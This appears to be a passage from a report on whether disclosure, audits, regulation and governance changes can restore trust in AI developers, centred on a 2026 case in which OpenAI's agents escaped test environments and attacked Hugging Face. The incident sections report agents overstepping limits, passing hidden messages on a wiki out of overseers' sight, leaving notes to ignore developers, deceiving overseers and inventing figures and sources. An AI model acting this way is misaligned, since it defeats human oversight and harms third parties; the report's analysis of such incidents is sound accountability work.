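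Even deposits can be a misleading measure of trust, because someone who expects the state to rescue its own bank takes little risk and may not trust the bank at all. For a later index of trust in Russian banks, *Quantitative Assessment of Trust Evidence from Russian Banking Sector* (2022), 457 experts helped weight the signals and ranked growth in uninsured deposits among the most important. That ranking makes sense because those savers would bear the loss themselves. Spicer and Okhmatovskiy's result also depends on what people think of the state. An AI developer that brought in a government as part-owner could gain trust among people who trust that government and lose it among those who don't.

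### When a whole industry repairs its reputation

A disaster at one company can discredit its competitors, which gives them a reason to police each other. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that required members to commit to codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and emergency planning.

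*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry association's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies. Members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members, and appear to have cut them more slowly. At that time the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies for breaking its codes. A heavily polluting company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

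King and Lenox measured pollution, not trust. If Responsible Care did reassure the public, some of that trust was misplaced, and opinion surveys alone could not have revealed that.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that they took the institute seriously because another bad accident anywhere might have shut down the whole industry. The institute graded each plant, and chief executives learned their competitors' grades at a private meeting, so a poor grade was embarrassing.

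Rees thought the institute also got much of its influence from the threat of government action. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's directors for change, and the company's top executives left.

His evidence concerns how the operators behaved. The institute kept its grades confidential to encourage operators to be frank with its inspectors, so local residents could not use the grades to decide whether to trust a plant. Residents could benefit from safer reactors without having any new reason to trust the company that ran them. AI developers that set up a similar body would also have to choose between candour among members and evidence for outsiders. Without a regulator or some power to punish, their body would look more like the early Responsible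 Care.

### Reforms open to an AI developer

The cases do not support a ranking of the six mechanisms, because the companies used several at once. The table therefore matches the mechanisms to AI reforms by analogy.

| Mechanism | Closest example | Reform open to an AI developer | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared explanation | Severn Trent's second investigation | Publish a full written report on a leadership crisis, by investigators whom neither side chose | Managers edit the findings before release |
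| Apology and penance | Severn Trent's refunds and Siemens's fines | Admit the specific failing, compensate anyone harmed and cancel the bonuses of those responsible | The penalty is too small to matter to the company |
| Formal control | Siemens's new rules and monitoring | Forbid the release of a model until a safety team with the power to refuse has approved it | Rules are so rigid that staff work around them |
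| Ethical culture | Severn Trent's site meetings and new targets for directors | Tie managers' pay and promotion to safety, and protect staff who report problems | Managers still reward speed above everything else |
| Transparency | Severn Trent's published performance figures | Publish safety test results on a fixed schedule, including failures | The company chooses which tests to run and report |
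| Trust transference | Siemens's hiring of Michael Hershman | Give a respected outside auditor full access and the right to publish criticism | The public does not know the auditor, or distrusts it too |

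## Does disclosing more restore trust?

Publishing more information is probably the easiest of these reforms for an AI developer to start, because it needs no new owner, regulator or auditor. Whether it restores trust depends partly on why people distrust the developer. Someone who thinks a company is careless wants different information from someone who thinks its chief executive lies.

### What each kind of disclosure can answer

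An investigation's findings most directly help people judge honesty. If directors accuse a chief executive of misleading them, a full report can set out what he told them, what he knew at the time and how he explains any difference. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review left out the conduct at issue, so readers had to trust the company on the point in dispute.

Disclosing the reasons for a leadership decision also gives evidence about honesty, but those reasons come from people defending what they did. If OpenAI's directors had given even two or three examples of the lack of candor they alleged in November 2023, employees could have compared them with what they had seen themselves, and Altman would have had something specific to answer. But without documents, most outsiders would still have had to choose between two accounts.

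Safety test results are mainly evidence of a developer's ability. Publishing a low rate of dangerous answers gives people some reason to think the developer can build a well-behaved model, but no reason to think its chief executive was candid with the board. Results are more relevant to honesty when people doubt the tests. Toner alleged that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes, and published results could help answer a charge like that if outsiders could repeat the tests.

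An incident report can make people trust a company's honesty more and its competence less, for example when the company admits that a model escaped from a test. How much credit the company deserves for honesty depends on whether anyone else would have found out.

### Experiments on open government

Governments are also suspected of hiding bad news, and researchers have tested whether openness helps them. *The effect of transparency on trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and three matching ones in South Korea, with 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students. The Dutch students visited web pages about local air pollution policy, and the Koreans visited pages about national policy on identity theft. A control group saw no website. Everyone then rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point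 scales.

Each experiment tested a different kind of openness. One website gave a complete account of how officials had reached a decision. Another described a policy's drawbacks as well as its advantages. In the last experiment, students saw clear, up-to-date results of a policy, which were good for some students and bad for others.

- The full account of a decision lowered the Korean students' rating of competence by 0.93 points, almost a quarter of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. It had no detectable effect in the Netherlands.
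- The balanced account of a policy lowered the Korean rating of competence by 0.4 points and again had no detectable effect on the Dutch.
- Dutch students who saw bad results thought the government less competent than those who saw good ones, but no less competent than students who saw nothing.

Neither of the first two kinds of openness detectably raised students' ratings of the government's honesty in either country. This is discouraging for a company whose honesty is in doubt, because a full account of how it makes decisions might be expected to help its reputation for honesty most.

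The researchers had predicted a worse reaction in South Korea because they considered Koreans more accepting of hierarchy and more focused on the long term. The results matched that prediction, but the two countries' experiments also differed in topic and level of government, so culture may not be the reason. The Korean samples were also small. Judging from the reported statistics, only about fifty students took part in the comparison that produced the 0.93-point drop.

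The control group also makes these experiments a poor match for a company in crisis. Students who saw no website had no particular reason to think that officials were withholding anything, but after Altman's dismissal, everyone who followed the news knew that OpenAI's directors had reasons they were not giving. Openness might do better when compared with such obvious secrecy, because in the experiments on accused individuals, refusing to comment never earned the best rating.

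Knowing that they can request information may not, by itself, make people trust an organisation more. In *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020), Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two survey experiments in which they told some respondents about their rights under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. Against the researchers' expectations, knowing about these rights had no relation to trust in government agencies, or a slightly negative one. Similarly, an AI company may gain little trust just by announcing a new disclosure policy.

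Evidence on AI is more limited. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% (about 31) were survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read. The review also concluded that trust in an AI system depends partly on the institution behind it. For example, a patient may trust a diagnostic tool because she trusts the health service. If the same is true of AI developers, detailed information about a model will do little to reassure people who distrust its developer.

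### Why a sceptic learns less from the same report

Bachmann and colleagues pointed out that a company's own disclosures are most persuasive to people who already trust it.

Suppose that one new model in five has a serious safety problem. An honest developer always reports the problem, while a dishonest one always publishes a clean report. Two people read a clean report. One thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer is honest, and the other, a sceptic, thinks there is a 30% chance. For each of them, the chance that the model has a hidden problem is now:

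Trusting reader: (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 7%

Sceptic: (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

Both readers' worry started at 20%. The clean report cut the trusting reader's worry by about two thirds but the sceptic's by only a quarter. It should also lower their confidence in the developer's honesty, from 70% to 65% for the trusting reader and from 30% to 26% for the sceptic, because dishonest developers publish clean reports more often than honest ones.

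Bad news is more persuasive. In this example only an honest developer admits to a serious problem, so an admission should convince even sceptics. Admissions by real companies are harder to interpret, because a dishonest company may admit to something that is about to become public anyway, or confess to small faults to distract from a large one.

AI developers face a further difficulty because an alarming story about a model also advertises how capable it is. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The blogger thezvi, apparently writing about the same episode, called OpenAI's report candid and said the company had kept it off its official account for fear that people would see it as self-promotional hype.

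### How much AI developers disclose

The best measure of disclosure across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models like those behind ChatGPT.) The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough, such as the sources of its training data, how much computing power it used or how it enforces its rules for users.

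The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that it had fallen to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

Some of the rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and many disclosed things for the first time. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some of the decline is real, because several companies stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its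 model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The gaps also limit how much outsiders can learn from safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable or safer.

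Four of the companies in the index also appear in Morning Consult's tracking of net trust among Americans.

| Company | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | +1.4 |
| Google (Gemini) | −6 | +6 |
| OpenAI | −14 | −2.2 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | −29 | −5 |

The companies whose transparency fell most also lost the most trust. But with only four companies, two unrelated rankings would match at least this closely by chance one time in six. Few Americans are likely to have heard of the index, so any connection is more likely to be indirect. A company that cares less about openness may also do other things that people dislike, or journalists may write more critically about companies that tell them less.

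### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide how much to disclose about a serious failure. During internal security tests in July, its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

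One day is fast, but Hugging Face had already gone public and could have traced the attack itself, so even a company that didn't value openness had reason to come forward. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage. His praise is better evidence than OpenAI's own account because his company was the victim.

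OpenAI's longer report of 26 August is stronger evidence of candour. In it, OpenAI admitted that an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Outsiders would have found this very hard to discover, and it made OpenAI look disorganised. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published their own report on the incident the same day.

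Nine days later, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that they had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such incidents. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards.

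On 16 September OpenAI published its new process and disclosed six more incidents. In one, an unreleased model had left notes telling its future self to ignore developers' instructions. In another, a model invented earnings figures for a county in California after failing to find the real ones. None seemed as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

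| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who revealed it first | Pressure on OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | A model escaped a test and posted to GitHub | OpenAI | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion, but nobody had publicly tied it to OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI identified its agents as the cause | The victim had already gone public |
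| 26 August | Staff had seen warning signs in May | OpenAI | Outside researchers were about to publish their own report |
| 4 September | Agents had taken over a wiki | Outside researchers | The researchers' report |
| 16 September | Six more incidents | OpenAI | OpenAI had promised new rules after the wiki report, and California's attorney general was investigating |

No outsider forced OpenAI to disclose the six incidents one by one, which counts in its favour, but the timing counts against it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out that OpenAI disclosed several other incidents only after the Hugging Face attack. The earliest of the six dated from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour "we've observed in the last six months", so the company may have found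 the older cases late, but readers can't tell from this how long it had known.

The reports also vary in how much they disclose. OpenAI counted 27 cases of the notes telling a model to ignore its developers, but said only that notes about deceiving a human overseer had occurred "many" times, according to Forlini. The company did not say how often a model had uploaded a file to invent a source for its answer.

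### OpenAI's disclosure process

Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. Employees who think OpenAI is wrongly keeping an incident quiet can appeal to senior leaders.

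Fixed deadlines make it harder to delay bad news until a convenient moment. But a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably go on the slow track, even though outsiders most need to hear about that kind of incident quickly. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it does not have to. Its own staff decide which track a case belongs on, and the final appeal goes to the executives a report might embarrass.

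Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no agreed disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to develop standards with other developers and regulators. Until then, OpenAI can keep an incident secret without breaking any rule of its own that outsiders could enforce. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events either.

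A sincere company also can't report incidents it doesn't notice. OpenAI catches much of its models' misbehaviour by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Its evaluations of Astra, the model it was then preparing to release, found that this reasoning had become substantially less useful for spotting misbehaviour. Published incidents could therefore fall while actual incidents rise, and readers who trusted the company's reports would be misled.

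### Polls before and after

None of the surveys described so far isolates the effect of these disclosures on trust. Gallup finished its 2026 interviews in May and Pew in June, and the Morning Consult figures above end in April. YouGov's British poll came out in October, after the disclosures, but its finding about AI companies in general doesn't show what people had thought in June or what they thought of OpenAI.

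Morning Consult's daily tracking may already include OpenAI's scores for July and September, but they would be hard to interpret. Most people would have learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own announcement or from news reports of it. A drop in trust on 22 July would reflect both anger at the attack and any credit for disclosing it, and nobody could tell how much further trust would have fallen if someone else had exposed the company. The wiki incident, which outsiders did expose, is only a rough comparison because it was less serious and came after weeks of bad publicity.

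Researchers could separate the two effects with a survey experiment. Everyone would read about the same incident, but half would read that the company reported it and half that outside researchers caught it. If about half of people trusted the company to begin with, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. They should also ask about honesty and competence separately, because answers to a single question about trust might not change if people thought the company more honest but less able to control its models.

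## Do outside checks on a developer restore trust?

A developer that publishes its own incidents and test results still chooses what to publish. Outside checks limit that choice. Independent experts can test its models and audit its conduct, the law can require it to report incidents and protect staff who speak up, and officials can investigate and punish it. These checks make problems harder to hide, but researchers have much less evidence on whether they make people trust the developer more.

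### Audits and model evaluations

Evaluators test a model. They may try to get it to help with a weapon or break out of a sealed computer system, and record how often it does. Auditors examine the company. They check whether it ran the tests it claims to have run, who saw the results, and whether anyone acted on them. Unlike test results, an audit can also be evidence of integrity, because auditors compare what managers did with what they promised.

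*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes audits in which a developer gives auditors access to restricted information, and the auditors either vouch for the developer's claims or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form. According to the paper, audits add to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has real consequences. Auditors who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

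American law on AI audits is very new. In July 2026 Illinois adopted a law requiring major developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two audit laws in September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The California laws set rules for who may audit a developer, but apparently not whether the developer must agree to an audit.

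The recommendations in a state report that Newsom released on 18 November would close that gap. California would set the safety standards itself and require independent testing while developers train, build and deploy their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

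### California's SB 53

The main California law in force is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

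- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also forbids developers from making materially false statements about such risks, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. So a company can now face legal consequences for breaking some kinds of promises. For example, if OpenAI put its 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research in its framework today and then broke it, the attorney general could sue.

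However, the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The chance of detection may also be low, because lawmakers removed an early version's requirement for independent audits from 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described what remained as more "trust" than "verify", since the state would mostly depend on insiders and incident reports to catch a developer breaking its own rules.

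Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow, and most of it requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it greatly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody reported injuries. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have concluded that the law did not require a report, which fits Tyler Johnston's complaint that American transparency laws don't cover such events.

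The public would not see the report anyway, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary that names no company. Officials may learn a good deal from the reports, but the summary will hardly help a citizen decide whether to trust OpenAI more than Google.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further, and it also covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

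| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Outside testing | Developer describes how it uses third parties | The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts |
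| Power over the product | None | The Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 600 violations of SB 53.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. If it doesn't, the Commission will have less power over the experiments that have caused the most alarming incidents than over finished products.

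### Whistleblowers and OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees often know things that nobody would think to show an auditor. In the Severn Trent scandal, the company's denial held until an employee took his evidence to a newspaper.

In May 2024, two months after OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise it or to reveal that the ban existed. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

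Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then reported on company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such powers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether he had signed them without noticing, which would be a lapse of care, or had known, which would make his apology dishonest. OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise.

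The dispute continued after the reversal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to punish criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from talking to federal officials. In August, Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, sent Newsom the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) about SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that he later vetoed.

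SB 53 gave staff part of what the open letter had asked for. A developer may not use a contract to stop safety staff from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and may not retaliate if they do. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must also pass the reports to their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

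Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised SB 53's secure channel and its duty to tell staff their rights, but thought the protections fell short overall. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to the press, as the one at Severn Trent did, and it does not ban agreements to avoid criticizing the company publicly, so long as staff can still talk to officials. Some of what Piper exposed could therefore happen again without breaking SB 53.

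### The official inquiries of 2026

Officials can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026), which had disclosed in July that its models had escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations.

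On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and deliberately left protections off the experimental models it was testing. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

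The complaint shows why legal compulsion matters. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September it had published six new incidents. The two numbers may not conflict, since one published incident could cover dozens of cases, but readers of OpenAI's reports could not have worked out the larger one. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, even his subpoenas have given him only part of the record.

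OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. No court has ruled on his allegations.

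On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, Axios reported.

The EU's AI Office had begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic by October. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It could open formal cases that month, although Faisal (2026) noted in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision might slip to January. These cases would be the first real test of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

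In the short run, outside inquiries are more likely to lower trust than to raise it, because investigators find and publish bad news. They could raise trust later if they clear a company, or if people see the company change. But a company that changes under a court order may get little credit, since people in Nakayachi and Watabe's experiments gave credit for monitoring only when a company had volunteered for it.

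### OpenAI's request for stricter rules

OpenAI has tried to get ahead of these inquiries by asking for more regulation, though a year earlier it had wanted less. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned against a patchwork of state laws, comparing it to trying to win the Space Race under state-by-state rules on transistors. It also lobbied against SB 53. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

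Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request OpenAI's policy team posted on LinkedIn. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and strengthen defences against models getting around internal controls. This describes the Hugging Face attack fairly closely. The post did not mention audits or shutdown controls, but OpenAI also wrote to Newsom asking for both, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In September, OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405 and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules.

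OpenAI may have changed its position because it learned from a frightening failure, or because it expects stricter rules anyway and wants to shape them. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often can't.

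The effect on competition depends largely on which companies the new rules would cover. If they kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt, and any barrier to competition would mainly affect other rich companies.

Asking for a law is also a weak signal of good intentions, because it commits OpenAI to little unless the law passes, and then its competitors must comply too. A company that wanted independent audits could hire auditors at once, give them full access and let them publish whatever they found. OpenAI did something close to this when METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the Hugging Face attack, but they examined one incident, not the whole company.

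### What people want from a checker

Most Americans want outside checks on AI developers. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Of these, 89% wanted the law to make AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted compulsory independent review. Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than four points on either question. The interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not create this demand.

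Respondents agreed much less about who should do the checking. Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half picked neither. The government was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time. Asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose AI companies. Many people seem willing to give the government the final say without much trust in its judgment, perhaps because they think someone has to decide.

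Only 9% of respondents thought companies that proposed rules were making a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 therefore reached a public already inclined to see it as a way to hold back competitors.

The choice of regulator also matters abroad. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI, and 37% trusted the United States. Several of the countries belong to the EU, which probably raised its figure. Even so, a developer trying to reassure people worldwide might gain more from satisfying EU regulators than US ones.

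### Whether checks raise trust once they exist

People can want outside checks on AI developers without trusting a developer more after it passes one. Similarly, someone may want inspectors in every restaurant kitchen and still avoid a local restaurant that passed inspection.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, came closer to this question. In the survey, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent verification. People who thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate also trusted AI more.

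Neither result shows that safeguards produce trust. The first relies on people predicting their own reactions, and they may overestimate how much a certificate would affect them. The second is a correlation, and people who trust easily may trust both the law and the technology. Both results also concern trust in AI systems, not in the companies that develop them. KPMG also has an interest in the answer, because accounting firms sell assurance.

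Experimenters have tested certificates more directly, with mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit raised trust and willingness to use it, especially for high-stakes decisions. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect and a 2008 study in which labels made no difference to trust, perhaps because participants didn't know what the label meant. Seals on shopping websites have worked better, raising users' trust and easing their worries. This may be because shoppers understand the risks of an online order better than those of an AI model.

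Who issues the certificate also seems to matter. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) most often chose an unbiased third party as certifier and had mixed reactions to companies certifying themselves. One wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Some worried that the technical detail on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The interviews again recorded preferences rather than measuring trust.

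These studies all concern products, and none tested whether an audit restores trust in a developer that has lost it. SB 53 isn't a useful test either. It took effect in January 2026, and Gallup found trust lower that May than a year before, but few respondents are likely to have heard of the law.

### Why a distrusted checker has little trust to lend

An audit transfers trust from the auditor to the developer, so it works only as well as the auditor's own reputation allows.

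Suppose a man thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless about safety. A sound auditor passes every careful developer and catches four careless ones in five. A captured auditor, one that puts its client first, passes everyone. If the developer passes, his new estimate of the chance that it is careful depends on how far he trusts the auditor:

90% sure the auditor is sound: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1)) ≈ 78%

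30% sure the auditor is sound: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)) ≈ 57%

A clean audit raises one person's confidence by 28 points if he trusts the auditor and by only 7 if he doesn't. If only 30% of Americans would choose the government over Anthropic to judge AI safety, government approval may barely change many people's confidence.

When an auditor publicly fails a developer, by contrast, it proves that it is sound, because in this example only a sound auditor ever fails anyone. Its next clean report will therefore carry more weight. A new AI auditor may need to fail a well-known developer before its approval is worth much to other developers. Developers who choose and pay their own auditors have little reason to hire one with that record. Britain's big accounting firms had the opposite problem, since they kept giving clean reports to companies such as Carillion until those companies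 collapsed.

Officials can also lose credibility if people think they are punishing an opponent. In Verasight's survey, taken while a Republican administration was fighting Anthropic, 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge AI safety, and 9% trusted Anthropic more. If that administration later declared Anthropic's models safe, its supporters might be the most reassured. A developer trying to win back its critics would do better with a checker those critics already trust, even though such a checker is more likely to publish something embarrassing.

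## Does changing who controls the company restore trust?

An outside checker can expose a problem, but the people who control a company decide what to do about it. In 2023 it was unclear who controlled OpenAI. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but within five days of doing so they gave way to staff and investors who had no vote. Since then OpenAI has reorganised under pressure from two state attorneys general, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public under its own rules.

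### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

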